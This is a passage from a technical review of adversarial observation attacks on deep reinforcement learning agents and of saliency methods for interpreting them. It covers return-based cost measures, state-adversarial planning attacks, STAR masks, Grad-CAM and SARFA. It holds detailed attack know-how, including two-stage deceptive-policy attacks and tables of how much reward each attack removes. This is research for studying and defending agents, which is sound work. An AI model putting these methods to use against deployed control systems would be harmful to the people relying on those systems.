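The same change in action values can count as promotion-dominated, suppression-dominated or balanced, depending on the reference used to measure it. With two actions, only the difference between their values affects the choice, and there is no unique way to divide a change in that difference into promotion and suppression. More actions help because the unaffected ones provide a reference. If there are six actions and a square raises the value of $a'$ alone, measuring advantages over the average value makes the promotion five times as large as the suppression, for a PSR of +2.3. With three actions, the ratio is exactly 2, which is Xu and colleagues' cut-off.

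What stays the same in every row, apart from the floor, is the sum. It equals the change in the gap between the two actions:

$$g_i=\big[Q(s',a')-Q(s',a^*)\big]-\big[Q(s'-\delta_i,a')-Q(s'-\delta_i,a^*)\big]$$

Any reference subtracted from both action values cancels out of $g_i$, which is 2 here and 0 in the common-shift example. With log-probabilities, $g_i$ is the change in the log-odds of the two actions. For an agent, $g_i$ is therefore a safer basic measure than the PSR, which makes sense only with a stated reference. $g_i$ also has to be computed without the floor $\xi$, because the floor hid the negative change in the first example.

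Log-probabilities suit agents whose networks output action probabilities directly. A DQN agent outputs action values, so using log-probabilities requires choosing a temperature $\tau$ and converting the values with $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. A very low temperature gives nearly the same split as advantages over the highest value, and a very high one gives nearly the same split as advantages over the average. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) offers some theoretical support for the conversion with its first theorem, which states that an optimal policy and its action values satisfy such a softmax relation. However, trained policies are only approximately optimal, and the theorem does not specify which temperature fits a given DQN.

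The common shift is worth reporting separately from the gap. Zhang, Tan and colleagues' benchmark includes an attack objective that lowers the agent's estimate of state value and ignores its actions, and they report that attacks on value estimates can be as damaging as attacks on the policy. A Dreamer agent computes its value estimate and its action from the same internal state, so a perturbation that changes the estimate by distorting this state will probably disturb the action too.

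### Untargeted attacks and continuous actions

Many attacks on agents have no target action and are meant only to move the agent away from its usual choice. For these attacks, $a'$ can be defined after the fact as the action the agent chose under attack, but if several actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the perturbation can change which one counts as promoted.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, 2017) defines an attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action in its current state. The action with the lowest $Q(s,a)$ could thus serve as a fixed target. This relies on accurate action values. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought these values close to optimal, but concede that nobody has proved this in general for deep networks. A fixed target also misdescribes an attack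 that succeeds by making the second-worst action more likely.

Another option is to treat every action except $a^*$ as a single alternative with probability $1-\pi(a^*\mid s)$. But both changes then depend only on the probability of $a^*$, so the PSR adds no information beyond that probability. If removing a square raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, the PSR is −0.96 regardless of how the other actions' individual probabilities change.

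Continuous control is harder still. A robot needs a torque or an angle for each joint, and its policy typically outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. Probability densities can take the place of probabilities. For a single joint, let the attack move the mean by $D$, and let removing square $i$ move it back by $m$, with $0<m\le D$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$. Scoring the original mean as the true label and the attacked mean as the target gives

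$$d_{0,i}=\frac{2Dm-m^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad d_{t,i}=\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}=\frac{m}{2D-m}.$$

The PSR now depends only on the square's share of the deviation. If an attack turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees and one square accounts for 1 of them, its PSR is $\log_2(1/19)\approx-4.2$. A square is suppression-dominated unless it accounts for at least two-thirds of the deviation, and no square can be promotion-dominated. The categories are no longer meaningful here, so it is simpler to report $m$ itself.

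In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) use a measure made for agents, the "action consistency ratio", to judge how stealthy an attack is, presumably because an observer is less likely to notice an agent that mostly acts as usual. This measure doesn't require finding a target. But neither the number of changed actions nor the size of a change in torque measures how much return the agent loses.

### What a changed action costs

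Return supplies the price. Let $\pi$ be the policy without an attack and $\pi_h$ the behaviour that results when the attacker replaces each observation $s$ with $h(s)$. Let $J$ be the expected return from the start of an episode. The performance-difference identity, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, gives the loss exactly:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(V^{\pi}(s_t)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

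The states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ come from the attacked episode, while $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ are the values of the unattacked policy in the true state. Each term is the expected return lost through one action. It equals the agent's expected return with no attack from that moment on, minus its expected return if it takes $a_t$ and then follows the unattacked policy.

The proof takes two lines. Since $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, the sum on the right has the same expectation as

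$$\sum_t\big(\gamma^tV^\pi(s_t)-\gamma^{t+1}V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big)-\sum_t\gamma^t r_t.$$

In the first sum, each term cancels part of the next. This leaves only $V^\pi(s_0)$, the return without the attack, if the value is zero at the end of the episode or discounting makes the last term vanish. The second sum is the return with the attack.

Because of the cancellation, the identity also counts each loss only once. If one wrong move guarantees that the agent will lose a point 50 steps later, the whole loss is assigned to that move. The steps in between add no further loss, because the state value is already low when they begin.

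Now take two states in which the network's outputs under attack are identical. With the full perturbation it outputs 45 for left and 47 for right, and with one square cleaned it outputs 48 and 46. In both states $d_0$ is 3 and $d_t$ is 1, so the PSR is $\log_2(1/3)\approx-1.58$. Let the perturbation and the saliency mask be the same too, which makes the IS equal. The true action values of the unattacked policy differ:

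| | $Q^\pi(s,\text{left})$ | $Q^\pi(s,\text{right})$ | Cost of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 50 | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| Second state | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The attack scores the same on every classifier measure in both states, but it does 100 times as much harm in the second. Switching to advantages or log-probabilities does not help, because they come from the same outputs on the perturbed input. All of these measures omit the values of the two actions in the true state.

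That suggests a price for each square. Let $a_i$ be the action the agent would choose with square $i$ cleaned. The square's cost is then

$$c_i=Q^\pi(s,a_i)-Q^\pi(s,a').$$

For an agent that samples its actions, the corresponding quantity is the expected $Q^\pi(s,a)$ with the square cleaned minus the expected value under the full perturbation. In the example above, cleaning the square makes the agent choose left again, so $c_i$ is 0.1 in one state and 10 in the other. If cleaning a square does not change a greedy agent's action, $c_i$ is zero, however much the scores change. If two squares can each fool the agent alone, $c_i$ is zero for both, just as both get low sensitivity scores in a classifier. Summing a square's $c_i$ over an episode does not give the effect of cleaning it throughout, because that would lead the agent through different states.

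A DQN agent can estimate $Q$ from the true observation, but its estimates may be poor, especially in states it rarely visited in training. In a simulator, one can instead return to the state, force the action, let the agent play on without an attack, and average the results of many runs. The identity also provides a check, since the estimates are wrong if the estimated losses in value over many attacked episodes do not add up to the measured fall in return.

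No action has a higher value than the one an optimal policy chooses. But trained policies are rarely optimal, so an attack can make an agent take a better action than the one it would have chosen. This is how a DQN agent in Space Invaders could score higher under the attack of Hussenot and colleagues than without it.

Studies of attacks tend to use looser bounds related to the identity. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) and *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) both start from bounds that Achiam and colleagues derived in 2017 for a training method. These bounds average one-step effects over the states that one of the two policies visits, then add a penalty because the other policy visits different states. The penalty contains the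 factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 for $\gamma=0.99$. If the largest expected one-step effect is 0.1 and the two policies' action probabilities differ by 1% on average, the penalty alone is 19.8, close to the 21 points that decide a whole game of Pong. Such bounds can justify the form of an algorithm, but they are rarely tight enough to show how much damage an attack does.

### The strongest attack as a reinforcement learning problem

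The identity measures how much an attack that has already happened reduced the return. To find the worst possible attack, an attacker has to plan ahead, because a perturbation now affects which states the attacker can exploit later. The state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, formalises this. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the agent in place of the true state $s$. The agent chooses its action from the false observation $\bar s$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$. The attacker tries to minimise the agent's return.

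If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own. The attacker's action is the choice of $\bar s$, the victim is part of the environment, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. The lowest return the attacker can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$V_{\min}(s)=\min_{\bar s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\,Q_{\min}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the victim takes action $a$ and the strongest attack continues afterwards. An attacker can look for the solution with the same algorithms that train agents.

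$Q_{\min}$ differs from the $Q^\pi$ in the identity. An action that looks harmless if the agent is not perturbed again can be the best one for the attacker, because it leads to a state where the next perturbation does great damage. The per-step losses in the identity still sum to the total loss, but a small loss at one step does not prove that the attacker gained nothing from it.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* warns that learning the optimal perturbations may take too long and that attackers generally lack access to the training environment. It therefore defines an optimal perturbation using the victim's ordinary action values, and shows that for an optimal policy, maximising the cross-entropy between the perturbed and unperturbed policies finds the same perturbation. This definition makes the perturbation optimal at each step, which is a weaker condition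 than achieving the lowest return over an episode.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a published measure of how much a perturbation reduces return. It distinguishes gradient-based attacks, which consider only the current step, from reward-based ones, which take future rewards into account. Its own attack trains two value networks on recorded attacks and uses them to compute the advantage of a perturbation, which is its expected marginal effect on future return. This is the advantage of the attacker's action, whereas the identity uses that of the victim's. It scores the perturbation as a whole, so it does not show which part of the image caused the effect, and the paper uses it to generate attacks rather than explain them. The paper reports an improvement of about 3% over an existing reward-based attack.

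### Attacks that only change actions

Many attacks involve no planning and only aim to make the agent act differently at every step. Qiaoben and colleagues ask when such an attack can achieve the lowest return. They treat an attack as a function $h$ that maps each state to a perturbed one within a distance $\epsilon$, and they compare different families of these functions. One family perturbs every observation and pushes the agent away from its normal action without steering it towards a particular alternative. Another does the same but may leave some observations unchanged. The largest family steers the agent towards the actions of a chosen target policy.

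A small grid world shows why perturbing every step can fail. One final square is worth +1 and another −1, and obstacles limit the routes. The best and worst routes both pass through a green square and leave it to the right. An attack that always discourages the normal action makes the agent less likely to go right there, and so less likely to reach the −1. The strongest attack would leave the agent alone in that square. Any measure based on changed actions therefore ranks the weaker attack higher there, because the stronger one doesn't change the agent's action.

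Leaving some observations alone works in this case but not in a second one, where the agent has to turn off in a particular direction at the green square to reach the −1. An untargeted attack does not control which wrong action it produces, so Qiaoben and colleagues can always place the −1 in a direction where the attack does not send the agent.

These existence proofs show that action-changing attacks fall short in some decision processes, but not that this is common. Qiaoben and colleagues also state that targeted attacks can produce every behaviour that the others can, "with an appropriate noise level". The proof covers the case in which the attacker can perturb without limit and imitate any policy. With a small $\epsilon$, the attacker may be unable to force the intended action, so experiments are needed to determine whether targeted attacks are stronger in practice.

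The experiments tested a two-stage attack. The first stage trained a "deceptive policy" to get as little reward as possible in the victim's environment. The second stage perturbed the victim's observation at each step to bring its action probabilities as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy. This resembles a targeted attack on a classifier, with a new target for every frame. The experiments compared this attack with an untargeted attack that maximises the change in action probabilities, and with an attack trained by reinforcement learning, the approach suggested by the state-adversarial process. The victims in the table are simulated walking bodies trained with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and the numbers are average rewards over 50 episodes.

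| Victim | No attack | Untargeted attack | Learned attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 1,869 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |

Both attacks that account for future reward did more damage than the untargeted one in every case, though the learned attack did only slightly more on Walker2d. In theory, no attack should beat the learned one, but the two-stage attack did so on three of the four bodies. The learned attack's training evidently did not find the best solution. Qiaoben and colleagues left this attack out of their Atari experiments because they considered training it too inefficient when an observation has more than 6,000 dimensions.

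The Atari results offer a more direct test. Qiaoben and colleagues computed each attack with both the one-step FGSM and a ten-step PGD. PGD is the more thorough optimiser, so it should generally change the agent's action probabilities more. If changing actions were the same as lowering return, it should also do more damage. These are the average scores of DQN victims over five games:

| Game | No attack | Untargeted, FGSM | Untargeted, PGD | Two-stage, FGSM | Two-stage, PGD |
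|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 275 | 210 | 194 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 80 | 172 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 189 | 211 | 308 | 7 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In Space Invaders, the agent scored more than twice as much under untargeted PGD, the more thorough attack, as under untargeted FGSM. In the two-stage attack, whose target is a policy trained to score badly, PGD did more damage than FGSM in every game except Pong, where FGSM had already reached the minimum score. Qiaoben and colleagues conclude that PGD is generally the stronger optimiser, but their results support this mainly for attacks with a harmful target.

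The pattern is not universal. Against victims trained with another algorithm, A2C, the untargeted PGD attack was again weaker than FGSM in Qbert, Space Invaders and BeamRider, but the two-stage PGD attack was also weaker than FGSM in Qbert (301 against 47). Against PPO victims in Space Invaders, the best two-stage and untargeted attacks were nearly equal, at 166 and 172. Five games per setting is also a small sample. Pong is at the opposite extreme from the grid world, because almost any sustained interference makes the victim lose every point, so planning can add little.

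### State-aware perturbations

The attacks above spread their perturbation over the whole observation. Zhang, Duan and colleagues' method, STAR, learns which parts of the observation to perturb, and it learns this from return. Its victims are two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, that observe their own body height, orientation, joint angles and velocities instead of an image. A small network produces a mask $M(s)$, which marks some of these variables as critical in the current state. The perturbation is

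$$\eta=\epsilon\,\big[\beta M(s)+(1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_sJ),$$

where $\nabla_sJ$ is the gradient of a loss that compares the victim's outputs with its normal action. With $\beta$ above one half, the critical variables get the larger share. The gradient sets the direction of each change, as in FGSM, while training adjusts the mask to reduce the victim's reward over the episode. The training objective also contains entropy terms, which Zhang, Duan and colleagues intended to make the perturbations selective and to disperse the states the robot visits.

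On Aliengo, STAR cut the average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, a 33.9% drop, while the best competing attack cut it by 28.4%. The published drops for ANYmal, 45.4% for STAR and 38.2% for the competing attack, appear to have been calculated with Aliengo's baseline by mistake. The corrected drops, based on the raw rewards, are 37.4% and 31.5%. Each average comes from 20 episodes. The gap between the two attacks is about two standard errors on Aliengo and four on ANYmal, so STAR's advantage is modest on Aliengo and clearer on ANYmal.

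STAR's mask is the more interesting result for interpretability. It concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a pattern that recurred periodically, possibly in time with the robot's steps. The competing attack spread its changes more evenly. Such a mask could replace the saliency map in the IS, which would then measure how much of any other attack falls on variables that lower return when perturbed. The variables would first need a common scale, because a length that combines radians and metres per second has no clear meaning.

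The IS risks being circular. A mask from STAR will give STAR a high score, and attacks that use an explanation to choose where to strike will also score high. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such attack, which uses saliency to target cooperating agents, and adds that these attacks work better when the explanation is more faithful to the agent. This is indirect evidence that saliency can locate real weak points, but the IS of these attacks mostly reflects how they were built.

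STAR's theory is weaker than its experiments. Zhang, Duan and colleagues derive a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, and both depend on a term $\delta(\mu,\nu)$ that sums, over all actions, the attacked probability minus the normal one. Probabilities sum to 1 with or without an attack, so as printed this term is always zero. The necessary condition therefore always holds, and the sufficient one holds only when the attack changes nothing or in other trivial cases. The two design principles they draw from these theorems, stealthy perturbations and dispersed states, may still be good ideas, but the theorems do not establish them.

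### Attacks with nothing to map

STAR still perturbs an observation, although it changes numbers instead of pixels. Action attacks, attacks on the dynamics and adversarial policies do not change the observation, so $\delta$ is zero and the IS becomes $0/0$. The problem with the PSR is harder to notice. Its formula gives every square $\xi$ for both changes, so a program would report a PSR of 0 and label the whole image "balanced". An analyst has to check for a perturbation first and treat both measures as undefined if there is none.

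Return-based costs survive in most of these cases. The performance-difference identity applies unchanged to an attack on the action, with $a_t$ as the action that the environment actually carried out. An attack on the dynamics needs a variant, since the agent may choose exactly the right action and still end up in a worse place. Let $P$ be the normal dynamics and $P'$ the altered ones, and let the reward depend only on the state and action. The same cancellation then gives

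$$J_P-J_{P'}=\mathbb{E}_{P'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V^\pi(s_{t+1})]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V^\pi(s_{t+1})]\big)\Big],$$

where the inner averages are over the next state, given the current state and action, and $V^\pi$ is the value under normal dynamics. Each term is the value lost because the environment responded differently.

The victim's environment includes its opponent, so this version also covers adversarial policies if there is an ordinary opponent to compare with. An attack that corrupts rewards during training may involve no interference when the agent plays. In that case, applying the original identity to the corrupted policy and one trained on uncorrupted rewards can show in which states the corrupted policy loses return.

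## Saliency maps built for agents

An interpretability score (IS) for an agent needs a saliency map for its mask. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2024, Saulières (2026) counts 32 publications that explain an agent's actions with saliency maps. Fifteen take the map from an attention mechanism, a module in the network that weights the parts of the image. This module usually has to be in place before training, so it is of little use for a victim that someone else has already trained. Ten alter the input and measure the response, and seven use gradients.

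These methods differ in which output they explain. Of the ten that alter the input, four measure changes in the policy and the state value, four measure changes in action values, and one uses the advantage. The same perturbation can produce a different IS depending on which output is used.

### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, remove information from one patch of the screen at a time. Earlier methods for classifiers often covered the patch with a grey square, but a square has edges and a colour of its own, which a network may mistake for an object. Greydanus and colleagues blend the frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ instead:

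$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\circ(1-M_{ij})+A(I_t)\circ M_{ij}$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades out over a few pixels around it. If the ball in Pong is at that spot, the blur smears it, and the network has less information about its position. The saliency of the patch is the resulting change in the output:

$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\lVert u(I_{1:t})-u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12\big(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

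Here $u$ is the vector of action logits, $V$ is the network's estimate of the state value, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with the newest one blurred. $S_\pi$ gives a policy map and $S_V$ a value map. Computing both maps at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame.

Like the promotion-suppression ratio, the policy map can be misleading for agents because it responds when all logits shift by the same amount. If a blur raises all six logits of a Pong agent by 1, the action probabilities stay the same, but $S_\pi$ is 3. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because the resulting maps looked sharper. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before computing $S_\pi$ would remove the shift.

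Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to agents trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and after the shot they highlighted only the ball. The researchers conclude that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a fully predictable opponent. Before seeing the maps, they had assumed from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

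However, the ball can be important to the agent even when it appears faint on the map. These agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the newest frame. If the network can predict the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring it once changes little. An attack that shifts the ball in every frame could therefore do great damage to the agent's play, even if the map leaves that region dark.

In Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the trained agent's policy map highlighted the ball and the paddle. Its value map highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames while the agent dug a tunnel there, because a ball above the bricks scores many points. Perturbing those bricks would therefore give a high IS with the value map and a low one with the policy map. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien while the agent was aiming at it, and the value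 map highlighted it once the agent had fired, so the gap between the two scores would change from frame to frame.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the method finds a dependence they had planted. At the top of each frame, they added "hint pixels" that encoded an expert agent's move, and they trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Eleven correctly picked the control agent after seeing the plain videos, and 18 did after seeing the same videos with saliency maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching twice, although many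 gave the highlighted hint pixels as their reason.

Blurring an empty area leaves it unchanged, so its saliency is zero however the network would react to an object there. Huang and colleagues' attack on Pong drew a fake ball on the screen. Unless that ball was close to the real one, it would fall outside a mask made from the clean frame, and the attack would have an IS near zero even though anyone can understand it. The remedy is to compute a second map on the attacked frame, as Xu and colleagues did for the target class of a classifier.

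### An action in place of a class

Blurring needs hundreds of runs of the network per frame, while a gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted Grad-CAM, a successor to the class activation map (CAM). It also adds up the feature maps $f_k$ of the last convolutional layer, but takes their weights from gradients:

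$$\alpha_k^a=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial h^a}{\partial f_k(u,v)},\qquad M_a=\mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^a f_k\Big)$$

The logit $h^a$ of action $a$ replaces the class score, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The ELU function leaves positive values unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0, whereas the original Grad-CAM sets them to zero. In a network with the pooling step that CAM requires, the derivative is the weight $w_k^a$, so the CAM and Grad-CAM maps are identical before the ELU. Grad-CAM also works without that step, so it doesn't require rebuilding or retraining the agent.

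Averaging the gradient over the grid is riskier for an agent than for a classifier. The label "dog" is correct wherever the dog appears in a photograph, but the right move in Pong depends on where the ball is. Suppose a unit detects the ball, and the network favours "up" when the ball is above the paddle and "down" when it is below. The gradient for "up" is then positive in the upper cells and negative in the lower ones. These values can cancel out in the average, leaving the ball off the map even though the network uses its position to choose the move.

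Weitkamp and colleagues judged their maps by eye, using frames from games one of them had played. They compared a Pong agent that won every game 21–0 with one that had trained for only 500,000 frames. The less trained agent's map followed the ball, while the better agent mostly repeated one winning shot and seemed to react little to it. The blurring method showed something similar for a different Pong agent, which is somewhat reassuring given the averaging problem.

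In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent had never learned to surface for air, and the map showed no strong response at the oxygen bar in the frames before the agent died. In the shooting game BeamRider, the map kept highlighting the display of remaining torpedoes, even when the agent chose an action that does not fire one. An attacker could test the effect of altering these displays, which Weitkamp and colleagues did not do. Hiding the oxygen bar should have no effect on this Seaquest agent, while altering the torpedo display might change what the BeamRider agent does.

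Grad-CAM is useful for the IS because it gives one map per action, so an analyst can compute separate maps for the original action $a^*$ and the action under attack, $a'$. But a region that raises every logit appears in both maps. Replacing $h^a$ with the difference $h^{a'}-h^{a^*}$ removes that region, and the mask then marks what favours one action over the other.

### Specific and relevant features

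*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a saliency method designed to address the common-shift problem. It requires only the action values. The paper's main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves its bishop to trap two black pieces. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so earlier methods mark it as important. SARFA is meant to have two properties. *Specificity* means a feature scores highly only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen action more than it lowers the others. *Relevance* means a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes the relative values of the other actions.

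To measure specificity, SARFA converts the action values into probabilities with a softmax and records how far the probability of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when a feature is removed:

$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a),\qquad P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

To measure relevance, it leaves out $\hat a$, applies a softmax to the remaining actions, and compares their distribution before and after the removal. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

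$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either input is low. The formula makes sense only for a positive $\Delta p$, that is, for features whose removal weakens the chosen action.

An invented example shows how the maps differ. The chosen action $a$ has a value of 2, and the alternatives $b$ and $c$ each have a value of 1. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 1, removing a knight lowers $a$ by 2, and removing a pawn raises $b$ by 2. The table also includes the map that Iyer and colleagues proposed in 2018, which is the fall in $Q(s,\hat a)$. The policy map uses the action values as logits, and the value map uses the highest action value as the state value.

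| Piece removed | New values of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Value map | Policy map | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |

The value map does not distinguish the three pieces. SARFA removes the queen but barely lowers the pawn's score, which would be 0.50 without the relevance term. If two alternatives start out equal, $K$ cannot fall below 0.59, and with only one alternative it is always 1. The relevance term can therefore lower scores further in chess, which has dozens of legal moves, than in Pong. The scores also depend on the units of reward. Dividing all the values in the example by ten reduces the knight's score from 0.59 to 0.09.

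Puri and colleagues tested their maps more thoroughly than most researchers do. According to Saulières, only 55 of 238 papers on explaining agents compare their method with another. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, either without a map or with one of three kinds of map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
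| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but if these figures are right, both earlier maps, theirs included, were worse than no map. In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores had an area under the curve of 0.92, so a piece the experts had marked outscored an unmarked one 92% of the time. The earlier maps did worse. Removing a piece the experts considered irrelevant left SARFA's figure at 0.92.

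Both tests measure agreement with human chess players. This is useful if the map is meant to teach people chess, but an engine may choose the right move based on features that people would not mark. An attack exploits the features the network responds to, whether or not they make sense to an expert.

SARFA would make the IS more specific to the action, but a map for $a^*$ would capture the suppression of $a^*$ better than the promotion of $a'$. A targeted attack can work by raising the value of $a'$, which changes how the alternatives to $a^*$ compare with one another. SARFA's relevance term lowers the score of features whose removal changes that comparison, so the promotion side needs a second map for $a'$ on the attacked observation. Puri and colleagues also concede that SARFA cannot mark the absence of something, such as an empty square in chess. Blurring has the same limitation for attacks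 that add an object.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

All these maps explain a network's outputs. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that this explains the network and not the agent, because training rewards the agent for results rather than particular outputs. In one of their examples, a car avoids a collision and earns the same reward whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, but a method that matches actions has to account for the difference. In another, an agent that must catch a ball and one that must dodge it may both move right in the same situation. One earns a reward and the other a penalty, yet Yang and colleagues argue that matching their actions gives the same explanation for both.

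Their alternative is to look for the smallest part of the image that lets the agent earn the same reward. A second network looks at the state $s$ and produces a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The trained agent, whose weights stay fixed, then acts on the masked image $s\cdot m$. The aim is for the reward to match what the agent would have earned with the full image. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, because it needs the gradient of the reward with respect to the action, and the environment is not a function that anyone can differentiate. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the search for a mask as a reinforcement learning problem of its own, with the reward

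$$\tilde r=-D\big(R(s,\pi(s)),\ R(s,\pi(s\cdot m))\big),$$

where $R$ is the game's reward function and $D$ measures the distance between two rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm can raise $\tilde r$ by trial and error without a gradient through the environment. Since a mask that hides nothing would match perfectly, the objective also subtracts $\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1$, a penalty on the total size of the mask. The environment resets after each step, so both actions always start from the same state.

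A version called RL-in-RL$^K$ compares two sums of discounted rewards over $K$ steps. For one, the agent sees full images throughout. For the other, it chooses its first action $\tilde a$ from the masked image and then continues with full images. If $K$ covers the rest of the episode, the sums estimate $V^\pi(s)$ and $Q^\pi(s,\tilde a)$. The difference $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,\tilde a)$ is the loss that the performance-difference identity assigns to one action. With a long enough horizon, this method therefore comes closest to mapping how much return the agent loses when its action changes.

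The one-step version has a weakness in games with rare rewards. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps bring a nonzero reward. On nearly all other steps, good and bad moves both earn zero, so the one-step reward doesn't distinguish them. Yang and colleagues still report sensible maps for such games, but the one-step reward can explain little of them. The maps may be sensible partly because the mask network reuses layers from the agent's network, which have already learned to pick out the important objects.

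Yang and colleagues compared the methods by having Atari agents play while seeing only what each method marked. The table gives average returns over five random seeds. The action-matching method also trains a network to produce a mask, but by supervised learning, with a loss that measures how much the agent's action changes when it sees the masked image instead of the full one. Gradients are available because only the agent's own network is needed to compute the action from the image.

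| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Reward matching does not clearly outperform action matching on this test. Both do much better than blurring and gradients, but partly because they train their masks to let the agent play from a masked image, which is what the test measures.

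The evidence against action matching comes from Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent has to keep to the right side of a lane. The action-matching mask marked the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. The reward-matching mask marked only the right line, except when the left one was the only line in view. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines one by one. The agent drove about as well without the yellow line and slightly worse without the left line, but its return collapsed without the right line. An action-matching mask trained by reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning also marked the yellow line, so the training method was not the cause. Removing the yellow line made the agent's actions on masked images harder to match, and adding two more yellow lines made them easier to match. The yellow line evidently helps to reproduce the exact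 steering angle, but this precision earns no reward.

A defender of action-based maps can accept all these results. The yellow line influences the steering, so a map of what determines the action should mark it. Yang and colleagues concede that such maps help people predict what the agent will do, and they describe reward-based features as more like a "safety boundary".

The example with the two balls is also weaker than it looks, because an action-based map can differ between the catching agent and the dodging agent. The map measures how an agent responds when a ball is blurred, and the agents' different networks may respond differently even if they choose the same action now. The experiment with the yellow line does not prove the claim that action matching marks irrelevant features. Action matching still marked the line for a new agent trained without it, but an agent that never saw a yellow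 line in training may still react to one when it appears, and adversarial attacks depend on such reactions.

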